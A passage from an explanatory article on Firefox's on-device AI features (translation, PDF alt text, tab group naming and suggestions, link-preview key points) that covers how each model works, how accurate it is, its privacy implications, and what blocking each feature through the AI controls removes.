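- the translation button in the address bar, in all tabs and windows, even while Firefox is translating a page
- "Translate page" in the main menu
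- "Translate selection" in the right-click menu
- the shortcut that can appear when someone types "translate" in the address bar
- the contents of about:translations, where people can translate text they type or paste.

Mozilla later found that a "Translate..." item in the More Tools menu was still visible after users blocked translation. It only opened the about:translations page, which by then explained that the feature was blocked. The engineer who requested the fix for the beta thought that people who turn translation off "may not want to see this menu item at all".

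Blocking also deletes the language files, but not the language detector, which is part of Firefox.

### Why the menu has no Enabled option

For key points and tab groups, Firefox records whether the user has opted in, using a separate preference from the ones that turn the feature on or off. Translation has only browser.translations.enable, which is on or off, so an Enabled option would not store any extra information. Users agree to the download by clicking Translate. nordzilla noted that, with only Available and Blocked in the menu, the code for enabling translation could probably never run.

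Mozilla's help page nevertheless lists an Enabled option and describes it as translating content automatically. nordzilla's comment and the April 2026 code are better evidence of how the menu worked then. The writer may have confused the Enabled option with the "always translate" option in the translation panel, a different setting that fits the description.

### Keeping translation while blocking everything else

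Translation was stef's example of why the menus should still work when the switch is on. Another person in the same Nightly thread knew people who wanted no AI features except this one, and someone else pointed out that website translation is older than the current wave of AI. Mozilla classes it as generative AI, so the switch blocks it unless the user makes an exception:

1. Open Settings and choose AI Controls.
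2. Turn on Block AI enhancements and confirm.
3. Under "On-device AI", set Translations to Available.

The exception has to be made after turning on the switch, which would overwrite an earlier one. One tester suggested the opposite order. Firefox also has to download the language files again, so anyone who had installed languages for offline use should reinstall them before going offline.

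## Image descriptions in PDFs

Alt text is a written description that an author adds to an image. Screen readers, which read aloud what is on a screen, speak it in place of the image. Blind people and people with low vision depend on it most. According to Mozilla's *Add alt text to images in your PDFs using Firefox*, it also helps some people with cognitive disabilities. Sighted readers can see it by hovering over an image in a PDF, but it doesn't appear in print.

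Mozilla's support page says that alt text is often missing from PDFs. It is often missing from web pages too. GitHub's *Your alt text passes automated checks. That doesn’t mean it’s any good* cites a 2026 survey of the top million home pages by WebAIM, a web accessibility organization, which found no alt text on 16.2 percent of images. Of the images that had alt text, 10.8 percent had text that described nothing useful.

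### Which images Firefox describes

According to the support page for the AI controls, Firefox suggests alt text when someone adds an image to a PDF. Mozilla's February 2026 announcement describes the feature more broadly, as adding descriptions "to images in PDF pages", which could mean the images in any PDF a user opens.

The support page is right. The original engineering task, Mozilla's *Use ML to infer alt text for added stamp annotations*, covers only "stamp annotations", which are pictures a user adds to a page. In 2024 Ziadé, who built the model, listed images already in PDFs as a future aim, except those containing only text, such as scanned book pages. Mozilla's August 2026 instructions still cover only images that users add.

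The feature is therefore for people who make or edit documents. A blind person who opens someone else's PDF in Firefox gets no new descriptions from it. Mozilla eventually wants to describe images across the web for people who use screen readers. In *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), Ziadé wrote that the software was now fast enough for that, but that the descriptions had to become more accurate first.

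### From picture to sentence

The user opens a PDF, clicks the image icon at the top of the viewer and chooses a picture. Firefox passes the picture to a model that runs on the user's computer. The first half of the model, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. The second half, a small language model, turns these numbers into a sentence, one word or piece of a word at a time.

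The encoder works on a small version of the picture, 224 pixels on each side, divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The 224 and the 16 appear in its full name, vit-base-patch16-224-in21k. The resolution is enough to recognize a cake with candles, but fine print on a scanned document is lost.

In August 2025, Mozilla's *Speeding up Firefox Local AI Runtime* reported that new software for running the models cut the time to describe an image from 3.5 seconds to 350 milliseconds on the same hardware. The first description takes longer because Firefox has to download the model.

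The description appears in an editing box with a note that Firefox created it automatically. The user can change it and click Save. Clicking Not Now discards any changes, but Firefox still adds its original description to the image, even if the user hasn't checked it, and shows a "Review alt text" button in the editor.

As a safeguard, Mozilla adds the words "Created automatically:" before the description for anyone who reads the PDF outside the Firefox editor, so they can decide how far to trust it or skip it. The label disappears once the user edits the text. That makes sense if the user has checked the whole description, but someone who fixes one word and misses another error also removes the warning.

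Mozilla doesn't use the picture, the description or the PDF for training.

### The 2024 model

Ziadé built the original 182-million-parameter model by combining a vision transformer (ViT), an image encoder from Google, with DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model that is a third smaller and twice as fast. Mozilla then compressed the parameters, as it does for translation, which reduced the download to about 180 megabytes, roughly ten times the size of Pavlov's English-to-Portuguese model.

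Mozilla chose its image description model partly for convenience. In *Building the Model Behind PDF.js Alt Text* (2025), Ziadé explained that the software Mozilla had picked for running models in Firefox came with an example project that used a very similar design. According to Mozilla, a Microsoft model gave better results in some cases, but the engineers couldn't yet convert it to the format Firefox needed.

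The model learned from two public collections of photographs with human-written captions: COCO, with over 120,000 images, and Flickr30k, with about 31,000. A model trained on such captions repeats their flaws. Annotators almost always called a person on a skateboard a man, for instance, and some used outdated or demeaning words.

Mozilla's *Help us improve our alt text generation model*, from November 2024, describes what the engineers did about it. They had GPT-4o rewrite the captions as short, neutral descriptions, trained the model on those, and gave it a list of about 800 words it must not produce. Firefox's private, on-device feature was therefore trained partly on text generated by a large model on OpenAI's servers, though no user's data was involved.

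A year later Ziadé measured how often the Flickr30k captions mentioned personal characteristics before and after the rewriting:

| Characteristic | Original captions | Rewritten captions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 0% |
| Race or ethnicity | 27% | 1% |
| Age | 19% | 17% |
| Nationality | 1% | 0% |

Age barely changed because it is often visible and relevant, as in a picture of children. These figures describe the training captions. They suggest that the model rarely guesses at gender or ethnicity, but Ziadé didn't count such guesses in the model's output. Neutral wording can also leave out relevant details. If a report on women's football includes a photograph of the team, "people playing soccer" omits that the players are women, and the author has to add it.

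The collections had too many pictures of cats and too few of vehicles, which rewriting captions couldn't fix, so Mozilla added photographs from Pexels, a stock photo site. Mozilla also built an app in which people correct the model's descriptions of random images, and the engineers train the next version on the corrections. Even so, Ziadé counted 6,210 kinds of object that had fewer than 50 examples each in the rewritten Flickr30k captions.

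### A possible successor

In December 2025, Firefox was still using the model trained on GPT-4o's captions. The second part of *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* describes a new design that Ziadé had tried by then. In the old design, the language model uses the picture at every word, through connections that Ziadé had to train from scratch because GPT-2 was built only for text. The new design supplies the picture once, as if it were the opening words of the sentence, and the language model continues from there.

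The new model is larger, with about 221 million parameters, but training adjusts only 2.2 million of them and is about five times faster. When Ziadé trained both designs on the same data, their scores on CLIP, an automatic measure of how well a caption fits its image, differed by only 1 to 2 percent, so users would notice little difference at first. Faster training would let Mozilla try out better training data more quickly, which Ziadé considers more important than a model's size.

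### How accurate the descriptions are

Mozilla's *distilvit*, the model's public information page, lists ROUGE scores, which measure how closely the wording of the model's descriptions matches that of descriptions people wrote. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 43 for single words and 17 for pairs of words. Its descriptions averaged about 11 words or pieces of words.

These scores are a poor guide to whether a description is true. "A man holding a red balloon" shares five of its six words with "a man holding a red kite", so it would score well despite getting the main object wrong, while a correct description in different words would score badly. The test photographs also came from Flickr30k, which was part of the model's training data, whereas people may well add charts, logos or scanned forms to a PDF.

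Mozilla's testers found serious mistakes in August 2024, while the feature was in test versions of Firefox. In *The Alt Text generation AI significantly misidentifies some images*, one tester reported that Firefox described an added picture of dice as balloons with ribbons. A user who noticed the mistake would replace the text with "Dice", and add the number or color of the dice if the document depended on it.

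The same tester added a driver's license several times and got a different wrong description each time. One described a person holding a screen, and another a map with people in the background. The feature described a technical drawing as a television showing people washing clothes. Dice were probably rare in the training data, and the other two images aren't ordinary photographs. Windows Report's *Hands-On Firefox AI*, an early test of the feature, found the descriptions "sometimes accurate". Mozilla has since retrained the model but still warns of mistakes on its support page, especially with complex images.

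More recent evidence comes from NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. Its developers tried to add offline image descriptions using the model that Mozilla had started from (NVDA's *Support image descriptions using local AI model*). The descriptions tended to include things that weren't in the image, particularly when it wasn't a photograph, so the developers put "Could be" before each one (NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*). In *Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha* (2026), a discussion that çiçek started, one tester still called the results "all but unusable", and a developer confirmed that the feature would not be in the next release.

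NVDA's developers then put Mozilla's model into an experimental version, according to NVDA's *replace the default model with Mozilla's distilvit*, but by May 2026 they had moved the whole feature to their longer-term plans. Christensen (2026), in *In-Process is out*, wrote that all the feedback from testers had been that the descriptions were very poor and, worse, inaccurate. The complaints began with the older model, so they don't show that Mozilla's version was bad. They do show that it matters whether the first person to get a description can check it against the picture. NVDA's users couldn't, while a Firefox user who has just chosen a picture usually can. Mozilla will face NVDA's problem if it extends the feature to the whole web.

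### What blocking removes

Blocking the feature deletes the model and stops Firefox from generating descriptions or downloading the model again. If the user only removes the model in the Add-ons Manager, Firefox will download it again. Descriptions already saved in a PDF stay because they are part of the file.

People who only want to stop the suggestions can do so without the AI controls. The editing box has a "Create alt text automatically" switch, and the PDF viewer's menu has an "Image alt text settings" panel where users can turn off the feature and delete the model.

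It is less clear from the code whether people can still write alt text by hand after blocking. Blocking turns off three preferences, including pdfjs.enableAltText. A comment in Mozilla's April 2026 code describes that preference as enabling alt text "regardless of method", which seems to include typing. But when Mozilla's engineers prepared to control this preference remotely, they described it as enabling "alt text generation" (Mozilla's *Add enableAltText variable to pdfjs Nimbus feature*, 2024).

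Two other pieces of evidence suggest that users can still type descriptions themselves. In Mozilla's *Flipping enableUpdatedAddImage pref also makes "Create alt text automatically" toggle visible*, the engineers made sure that the editing box still opens when automatic descriptions are unavailable, but without the switch for them. Waterfox, the Firefox variant whose developers ruled out large language models, has a similar box. Its *Add alt text to images in PDFs* explains, without mentioning AI, how to type a description or mark an image as decorative. A Firefox user who blocks the feature can therefore almost certainly still write alt text.

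### The case for keeping it

In its guide to turning off AI, Mozilla suggests enabling PDF alt text "to improve accessibility", even for people who block other features. The main argument is that blocking alt text affects later readers who can't see the picture and had no say in the setting, whereas someone who blocks translation or the chatbot gives up something they might have used themselves. Many authors also forget alt text or don't know it exists, and an automatic draft brings it to their attention.

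Several common objections to AI are also weaker here because the picture never leaves the computer and the user sees the draft description before saving it. The developer Simon Willison called the feature "a great application of AI" in June 2024, describing it as a suggestion for a human editor to adapt and improve.

The argument against generated descriptions is that good alt text depends on why the picture is there, which the model can't know because it receives only the picture, without the surrounding document. Jake Archibald, who had explained the planned kill switch in December, gives an example in *Writing great alt text*. If a photograph of a café and a restaurant illustrates an article about a dispute between them, the alt text might just name the two storefronts, but it should include the color of the buildings if the dispute is about that. An author who knows why the picture is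 there can write the description in less time than it takes to check and correct a draft.

A wrong description can also be worse than none. If an image has no description, a screen reader announces that it is missing or skips the image. A wrong description such as "balloons with ribbons" misleads the listener, who has little reason to doubt it beyond the label.

The feature is most useful to people who often add ordinary photographs to PDFs, would otherwise leave them undescribed, and will read the draft description before saving. Those who mainly add charts or scanned documents lose little by blocking it, provided they write the descriptions themselves. The feature works only when Firefox is running in English. In September 2025, Ziadé listed support for more languages as work still to do.

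To make an exception for image descriptions, the user follows the same steps as for translation but sets "Image alt text in Firefox PDF viewer" to Enabled. On its support page, Mozilla still describes automatic alt text as experimental and says it may not be available to everyone yet. The feature also requires "remote improvements", a setting that lets Mozilla change features between updates, so people who have turned that setting off for privacy may not get automatic alt text at all.

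## Tab group names and suggestions

A tab group keeps several open tabs together under one colored label. Mozilla added groups to Firefox in early 2025, after they became the most requested feature on Mozilla Connect, its forum for ideas. It added the AI suggestions that July.

One menu on the AI controls page covers both naming a tab group and suggesting other tabs for it, though they use different models. Mozilla calls both generative AI, but the suggestion feature only picks from tabs that are already open.

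To create a group, a user drags one tab onto another, or right-clicks a tab and chooses "Add Tab to New Group". Firefox fills in a suggested name, which the user can change. If other tabs in the window look related, a "Suggest more of my tabs" button lists them, and the user picks which to add. Mozilla's *How to use AI-enhanced tab groups* advises reviewing both the name and the tabs, since the AI can make mistakes.

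### From page titles to a name

The names people give their tab groups are hard to guess. When Mozilla's engineers interviewed users at the start of the project, they found that names were usually one or two words long. Over half were specific, such as the name of a friend, a town or a video game, according to Mozilla's *Under the hood* (2025). A model that always suggested generic names such as "Travel" or "Shopping" would often miss what the user had in mind.

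Firefox first looks for words that set the group apart from the other tabs in the window. It uses a variant of TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a word a high score if it is common in one set of texts and rare in another. For example, "Boston" scores high if it appears only in the group's titles, while "Google" scores low if it appears in titles all over the window.

Firefox then combines the top three keywords with page titles from the group and gives this text to the naming model. Mozilla's engineers described using three random titles, but in the April 2026 code, Firefox takes the keywords from the first three titles and passes up to ten titles to the model.

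The model writes a label of at most six words or pieces of words. Firefox then cuts the label at the first repeated word, so "Boston Trip Trips" would become "Boston Trip". It also discards the labels "None" and "Adult Content". According to Mozilla's *Model Card for Smart-Tab-Topic*, the model may produce "None" when it is uncertain and "Adult Content" for inappropriate pages.

One of Mozilla's automated tests checks that the model gives these names to single pages:

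| Page title | Name |
|---|---|
| The Best Trail Running Shoes | Trail Running Shoes |
| Top Web Sites Across the Web | Web Sites |
| Smart Tab Groups - Usability Testing Script | Usability |
| Tutorials/Setting up a server Wiki | Linux Tutorials |

The first three names are shortened titles, but the fourth includes "Linux", which isn't in its title. The model presumably added it because many servers run Linux. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong for a page about Windows servers.

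If the group consists of a single web search that the user started from Firefox's own search box, and the search words are no longer than 26 characters, Firefox normally uses them as the name instead of running the model.

### How the naming model shrank from 1 GB to 57 MB

Mozilla's engineers trained the model on invented tabs to avoid collecting people's real ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 make up the browsing of 50 imaginary users and suggest short names for the resulting tab groups. They also added real page titles from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. People corrected the first 300 names by hand, and the engineers gave these to GPT-4 as examples for the rest. Mozilla has published the training code but not the training data.

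The engineers began with flan-t5-base, a general text model from Google, and trained it further on more than 10,000 examples. The result took up about 1 GB, a lot to download for the sake of naming tab groups. They reduced it in three steps:

1. They trained a much smaller model, t5-efficient-tiny, to imitate the large one.
2. Partway through this training, they removed two layers from the half of the small model that reads the titles and two from the half that writes the name.
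3. They stored each parameter in one byte instead of four.

The first step, distillation, resembles how Mozilla makes its translation models, but here the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word, instead of from finished output. For a group of tabs about a trip, the teacher might give "Boston" 60 percent, "Travel" 30 percent and "Recipes" almost nothing (these figures are invented). The student then learns that "Travel" is a decent second choice, which it couldn't learn from "Boston" alone.

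The final model is 57 MB, about an eighteenth of the original size. Storing each parameter in one byte accounts for a factor of four, and the smaller design accounts for the rest. Mozilla reported "only a modest reduction in accuracy" but gave no figure. In Mozilla's *[meta] Implement Smart Tab Groups*, the engineers told testers to expect the download to take 10 to 15 seconds.

### How Firefox finds related tabs

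Firefox uses a second model to turn each tab's title into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which helps Firefox find many related tabs that a word-by-word comparison of titles would miss. For example, "Cheap flights to Boston" and "Logan Airport arrivals" share no words, but someone planning a trip would probably want both in the same group.

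The model is a version of MiniLM, a small language model. It converts each text into 384 numbers, according to its information page, *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. The main file in Mozilla's *smart-tab-embedding* is 90.9 MB. Firefox uses a version with 8-bit parameters, which should be about a quarter of that size.

Before making the embeddings, Firefox usually removes a short ending such as "- Mail" or "| News" from a title. Otherwise two unrelated articles could look similar because their titles end with the same newspaper's name.

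Firefox compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction when each list of numbers is treated as an arrow. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and -1 for opposite directions. Firefox adds 1 and divides by 2, so the scores run from 0 to 1 and unrelated titles score near 0.5.

Each tab outside the group then gets three scores:

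- **Name:** how similar its title is to the group's name.
- **Title:** how similar its title is to the closest title in the group.
- **Site:** what fraction of the group's tabs come from the same website. Firefox counts docs.google.com and mail.google.com as different sites.

For a group that has a name, Mozilla's April 2026 code combines the scores like this, with the weights rounded here to three decimals:

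```
z = 0.102 × name + 0.549 × title + 0.349 × site − 0.074
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The second line turns z into a score between 0 and 1. Firefox suggests every tab that scores at least 0.59, highest first. If the group has no name, Firefox uses a threshold of 0.123 and different weights, which base the score almost entirely on the title.

### An example with five tabs

Suppose a user has five tabs open and puts one of them, "Cheap flights to Boston", in a group called "Boston Trip". The similarity scores below are invented, but the weights and the threshold are Mozilla's.

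| Other open tab | Name | Title | Site | Probability | Suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your account (same travel site) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Boston hotel deals | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Fenway Park tours | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.58 | No |
| Lasagna recipe | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 | No |

For the hotel page, z is 0.102 × 0.80 + 0.549 × 0.78 − 0.074, or about 0.436, which gives a probability of 0.61. The tour of Boston's baseball stadium falls just below the threshold, although the user would probably want it.

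The account page ranks first because it shares a site with the flights. With these weights, a shared site counts for so much that Firefox would suggest almost any page from it, whatever the title. That suits people who group their tabs by website, a habit Mozilla's engineers had noted, but not someone with a dozen unrelated pages open on one large site. If the group had no name, the account page would score 0.119 and miss the lower threshold of 0.123, but the hotel page would still pass.

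The probabilities are useful for ranking tabs but make little sense as percentages. A lasagna recipe that gets 0.56 for a Boston trip group doesn't have a 56 percent chance of belonging there. With the weights for named groups, the probabilities can only range from 0.48, for a tab that scores zero on everything, to 0.72, for a perfect match.

### Why Mozilla replaced clustering

Mozilla's engineers first tried clustering, which groups all the tabs by how close their embeddings are. They switched to logistic regression, the method in the formula above, after finding that weighting the name, title and site differently improved the results. To find the weights, they tested each version on more invented tabs from GPT-4's imaginary users and checked which tabs it assigned to the correct group.

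Mozilla measured precision (how many of the suggested tabs belong in the group) and recall (how many of the tabs that belong get suggested), and reported an 18 percent improvement over the older clustering method. Because that figure is relative, it doesn't show how often the suggestions are right. It also comes from invented tabs, which are probably tidier than those in a real person's browser window.

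Speed was another reason to use logistic regression. The typical user of the feature has about 25 tabs open, but some have thousands. K-means, a common clustering method, requires the number of groups to be set in advance. The April code still contains a version that runs k-means with several numbers of groups and keeps the best result. For 300 tabs, it would try every number from 2 to 11 three times, for a total of 30 runs, while logistic regression scores each tab once.

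Mozilla found that this improved the 99th-percentile time, within which 99 out of 100 runs finish, by 33 percent compared with k-means. Both methods first have to make an embedding for every tab, which may be why the gain isn't larger.

The code also offers a simpler third method, nearest neighbor, which compares only embeddings and has no separate score for the website. Firefox uses nearest neighbor unless a preference specifies one of the other methods. Mozilla's tests run nearest neighbor and logistic regression on the same set of tabs, starting with one tab in a group called "Travel Planning". Nearest neighbor suggests five tabs and logistic regression suggests three. Logistic regression leaves out an article about travel restrictions and COVID-19, but also a page of hotel deals, which seems to fit the group's name better than the two pages of tourism research it keeps.

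Clustering is still useful when there is no group to start from. Smart Window's separate Auto Tab Grouping feature uses clustering to create whole groups, according to Mozilla's *[Models] Improve Clustering for ATG* (2026).

### Limits, languages and data

Mozilla's April code sets several limits on suggestions:

- Firefox processes at most 300 tabs at a time, so that the model doesn't crash.
- It compares other tabs with no more than three tabs from the group.
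- It suggests at most ten tabs.
- It leaves out pinned tabs, tabs that are already in another group, and blank or new-tab pages.

Suggestions come only from the current window, and Firefox checks at most 300 of that window's tabs. The limit counts tabs in other groups, even though Firefox later excludes them. Someone with 1,000 tabs in one window gets no suggestions from most of them, although people with that many tabs arguably need the most help.

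Both functions work only when Firefox itself is running in English, in any regional version. Firefox doesn't check the language of the pages, so a user with French pages open can still ask for suggestions, but the naming model was trained on English titles and will probably do worse on French ones.

Mozilla's accessibility team found problems when it tested the feature in an early version of Firefox 139. Screen readers couldn't identify the checkboxes for some suggested tabs, and they skipped part of the text on the consent screen. People using screen readers also couldn't clearly tell when Firefox had found nothing to suggest. The team recommended fixing these three problems first because they kept people with disabilities from using the feature at all.

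Mozilla says on its help page that the feature reads the titles and descriptions of open tabs. The April code can include descriptions but leaves them out by default. It also uses each tab's address to identify the website, which Mozilla doesn't mention on the help page. All of this happens on the user's computer, and Mozilla doesn't receive the addresses.

Firefox records usage statistics when someone accepts or cancels a suggestion. For tabs, these include how many were open, how many Firefox suggested and how many the user kept. For names, Firefox records the lengths of the suggested name and the user's final one, and the number of single-character changes between them (changing "Trip" to "Trips" counts as one). Mozilla doesn't see the names themselves, but it can use these figures to estimate how often people rewrite the suggestions.

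### The processor complaints of August 2025

A few weeks after Firefox 141 introduced the suggestions, users on Reddit complained that the browser was overworking their processors. One traced the problem to a Firefox process called Inference, whose processor use jumped between 0.05 and 130 percent. Stopping the process made Firefox unstable. Another said an AI process for grouping tabs was draining a laptop's battery. Tom's Hardware's *New local AI integration into Firefox spurs complaints of ‘CPU going nuts’* also linked the problem to tab groups, though its writer didn't seem to have the feature yet and couldn't reproduce the problem.

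The Inference process runs models for more than one feature, so its name alone couldn't show which feature was responsible. Mozilla's *Abnormal CPU spikes in Firefox 141* documents the investigation Ziadé opened. The engineers saw no spikes when they tested tab grouping by itself. One user said the problem occurred only with the tab suggestions setting turned on, but they weren't using tab groups in the video they sent.

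The engineers instead suspected a trial of semantic history search, which helps people find pages they have visited without remembering the exact words. This search also uses embeddings, which Firefox was preparing in the background. The user who had sent the video confirmed that the trial was active on their computer.

On 13 August, a Firefox spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Mozilla had accidentally released a performance bug with this address bar feature and reversed the rollout. The engineers then moved the search to a faster system for running models, which roughly halved the spikes, to 22 percent. Processing the history in smaller batches reduced them to about 12 percent, which the engineers considered acceptable. Firefox 143 included the fix.

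Mozilla's account is convincing because the spikes didn't appear without the history search and shrank when the engineers changed that search. It doesn't explain why the user saw the spikes only with tab suggestions on. But that user later failed to reproduce the problem in six attempts, which fits a background job that had finished. If Mozilla is right, blocking tab group suggestions wouldn't have helped, because doing so doesn't affect the history search.

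### Ordinary tab groups after blocking

When a user blocks the AI feature, the April code doesn't change existing tab groups or the settings for ordinary ones. The user loses the suggested names and the button for finding more tabs, but can still do everything described in Mozilla's *Tab groups in Firefox* by hand, such as naming and coloring a group, saving it for later or ungrouping its tabs. A name that the user accepted from the model before blocking should also stay, because the blocking code doesn't change it.

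The menu doesn't let users keep one function and block the other. Someone who wants the suggested names but not the help finding tabs has to leave the whole feature enabled and ignore the button.

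## Key points in link previews

When someone holds the mouse button down on a link for about a second, Firefox opens a small card about the linked page. The card shows the page's title and, if available, a short description, a picture and an estimated reading time. None of that needs AI. heise online's *Like Wikipedia* compared the card to the previews Wikipedia shows when readers hover over a link, except that Firefox's work on any site.

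The key points are up to three short sentences in the lower part of the preview card. An on-device model generates them only for people who have opted in. Anyone who declines still gets the rest of the card. However, blocking the feature from the "Key points in link previews" menu on the AI controls page removes the whole card.

### From a link to three sentences

Mozilla's *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox* (2025), by Ed Lee, explains that Firefox requests the linked page and reads its HTML, the code that contains the text and layout, without running the page's scripts. Firefox sends no cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a visitor, so the site responds as if the reader were logged out.

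Firefox then looks in the HTML for information the page's author supplied about the page. Many pages have Open Graph tags, which specify the title, description and picture that social networks show when someone shares a link. Firefox puts the same details on its card.

The key points depend on the article itself. Firefox extracts it with Reader View, an existing feature that strips a page down to its main text and estimates how long it takes to read. Mozilla's code from April 2026 then prepares the text for the model:

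1. Firefox removes emoji and splits the article into sentences.
2. It drops any sentence with fewer than five words or 14 characters, and any that doesn't end in punctuation. This gets rid of most headings and button labels.
3. It gives the first six remaining sentences to the model, with an instruction to rewrite them "in at most three very short sentences".
4. It shows each sentence on the card as soon as the model has finished it.

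The model therefore never receives most of a long article. This works well for news stories, which usually start with the main facts. But if a product review opens with an anecdote and gives its verdict in the last paragraph, the key points would describe the anecdote. The filter can also drop important sentences. "Don't buy it." has only three words, so the filter would remove it even if it were the first line.

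Firefox instructs the model to focus on the "main key point", in the singular, but displays each sentence as a separate key point, so three key points may be parts of a single point.

Firefox also checks the output against a list of blocked words. If a sentence contains one, Firefox discards that sentence and stops, so an article on a sensitive subject may get fewer key points or none. Mozilla can change the instruction and the number of input sentences remotely.

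### What the website learns

The model runs on the user's device, so no AI company receives the article, but the website does receive a request for the page, as it would if the user had clicked the link. A reader commenting on *Firefox 142.0 released* (2025), on the technology news site LWN, objected that fetching links the user hasn't clicked allows tracking and that some links have side effects.

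Firefox fetches a page only when the user asks for a preview, which weakens the objection. It also leaves out cookies, which prevents most accidents because a "delete" link usually works only for someone who is logged in. But some links, such as an "unsubscribe" link in an email, contain everything the site needs to process the request, so previewing one could have the same effect as clicking it.

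The missing cookies make previews less useful on sites that require a login. One person using Yahoo's webmail kept getting cards that advised them to log in to Yahoo while they were reading their email there.

Firefox also records usage statistics about previews. In Mozilla's April code, these include how the user opened the card, how long it stayed open and the article's length to the nearest hundred characters, but not the page's address or text.

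### The largest model of the four on-device features

The model is SmolLM2-360M, a small language model from the AI company Hugging Face. It has 360 million parameters, about twice as many as the model that describes images in PDFs. The download is 369 MB, compared with 57 MB for the model that names tab groups. Mozilla chose it after comparing models on criteria including speed, relevance and consistency, and was still using it in April 2026, a year after the first public tests.

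At first, Firefox ran the model with wllama, a version of llama.cpp that works inside a browser. The April code specifies "best-llama" instead, which suggests that Firefox now selects the fastest version the computer supports.

In Mozilla's early tests, most people saw the first key point within four seconds and each later one within another second. At that rate, all three would take up to six seconds, plus one for holding down the mouse button. Many pages open faster than that. The wait put off the reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Firefox 139’s new AI-generated link previews*, who otherwise liked the idea. Chipp.in, a technology news site, found the key points too slow to be useful on a fairly old computer, though the card itself appeared quickly.

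The minimum of 3 GB of available memory applies only to the key points, according to Mozilla's *Preview webpages in Firefox with link preview*. Firefox handles one request at a time to limit memory use, but in a case reported to Mozilla's bug tracker in February 2026, the process running the model grew to 1.5 GB before it stopped producing key points. Firefox eventually ended the process and freed the memory.

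### English pages, and not in the EU

Key points work only when both Firefox and the page are in English. *Try out Link Previews in Firefox Labs 138 and share your feedback* (itskaren, 2025) listed language support among the feature's known limitations. Some early testers changed a preference to allow other languages and told Mozilla that the model could handle them. According to Chipp.in's article, the key points then often came out in English anyway. One person who reads the news in Vietnamese said they would never use a summary in English.

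Firefox also withholds key points in certain countries. The default settings for Firefox 145, in Debian's *firefox.js*, list 32 of them: all 27 members of the European Union, plus Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Regulation is the most likely explanation, because the list closely follows legal borders. Language can't be the reason, because Ireland is on the list and the United Kingdom isn't. In Engadget's *The war on links escalates with Firefox's experimental AI previews*, a reporter in France suggested that the reason might be the risk of taking readers away from publishers.

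### How accurate the key points are

Reviewers who tried the feature before its general release disagreed about its quality. Another article on Chipp.in called the key points "quite good" and usually enough for a quick overview. OMG! Ubuntu (2025), a site about the Linux system Ubuntu, tested them on its own articles and found them "banal, boilerplate and routinely wrong". That reviewer knew what the articles said and could therefore notice mistakes more easily than most people.

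In *I Tried This Upcoming AI Feature in Firefox*, It's FOSS, another Linux site, reported good key points for most articles but described one failure. For a story about China's 34 percent tariff on American goods, the first two key points were about a meeting of chief executives in China. The third gave the correct tariff but attributed the announcement to Xi Jinping instead of the Chinese authorities.

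These look like two different kinds of mistake. The points about the meeting were true, so the model probably didn't invent them. Firefox may have extracted text from another story on the same page, in which case a better model would have made the same mistake. Xi's name was more likely the model's own error, and it is harder to catch because the name is plausible and the rest of the sentence is right.

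In July 2025 a Mozilla employee told testers that the team was improving the model's output before offering the feature to more people. The model stayed the same, so any improvement must have come from changes to the instruction, the filters or the text that Firefox extracts. At least one user saw no improvement, and replied to Mozilla's post about the release to complain of "a summary full of errors and nonsense" that saved them 20 seconds of reading.

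Firefox can't generate key points for every page, and several testers repeatedly got a message saying so. This happens, for example, if Reader View finds no article or the page isn't in English.

A mistake in the key points usually does less harm than one in an image description, because the reader can open the page and check. But a reader who sees a wrong summary and decides not to open the page won't discover the mistake.

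### Previews that people opened by accident

Lee's first version opened the card when the user pressed Shift and Alt over a link. By June 2025, Mozilla was also testing two other methods: holding down the mouse button, and pressing Shift alone while hovering over a link. The Shift method caused problems because people also hold Shift to select several items in a list. A Yahoo webmail user got a card each time they tried to select a range of emails, and spent an hour looking for the cause. A web developer reported that the method broke an application that also used Shift.

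Mozilla dropped the Shift method before the general release and kept the long press, along with "Preview Link" in the right-click menu. An employee said the team counted cards closed within a couple of seconds as accidental, and the long press produced far fewer accidental cards. The long press still causes problems on some devices. One user had to turn it off on a Steam Deck, a handheld game console, because pulling the trigger to click sometimes took long enough to count as a long press.

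Accidental previews became more noticeable when Mozilla turned the cards on by default in Firefox 146, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The first card a user opens shows a request to download the model, with a large "Continue" button and a smaller "Cancel" one. Screenshots of this request spread in December, when Mozilla's AI plans drew a backlash, and many people took it as proof that Mozilla was forcing AI on them.

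A Mozilla designer replied on Reddit that the card works without AI and that people can click "Cancel". This was correct, but someone who opened the card by accident had no way to know it, because they saw only a request to install an AI model. Mozilla also told users that most people who try link previews are still using them four weeks later. That figure covers link previews as a whole, so it doesn't show how many people want the key points.

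### Whether publishers lose visits

Engadget's reporter compared the key points to Google's AI summaries, which can answer a question so fully that readers don't visit the source sites. Publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions need those visits. The reporter added that it wasn't clear whether Mozilla paid publishers for using their articles.

Alongside the August 2025 release, laustin wrote in Mozilla's post *Try Link Previews in Firefox 142* that an experiment had shown that previews save people time "while keeping healthy engagement with the publishers who create the content". The post gave no figures. Mozilla should have some, because Firefox records when someone clicks through from a preview card to the page and whether the card was showing key points.

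The design partly supports Mozilla's answer. Three sentences based on the start of an article replace less of it than a full summary would, and the card includes a link to the page. A preview may also persuade some people to open a page they would otherwise have skipped. But if a reader doesn't open the page, the publisher has sent it and earned nothing, because Firefox doesn't run the page's scripts and so most advertisements never load.

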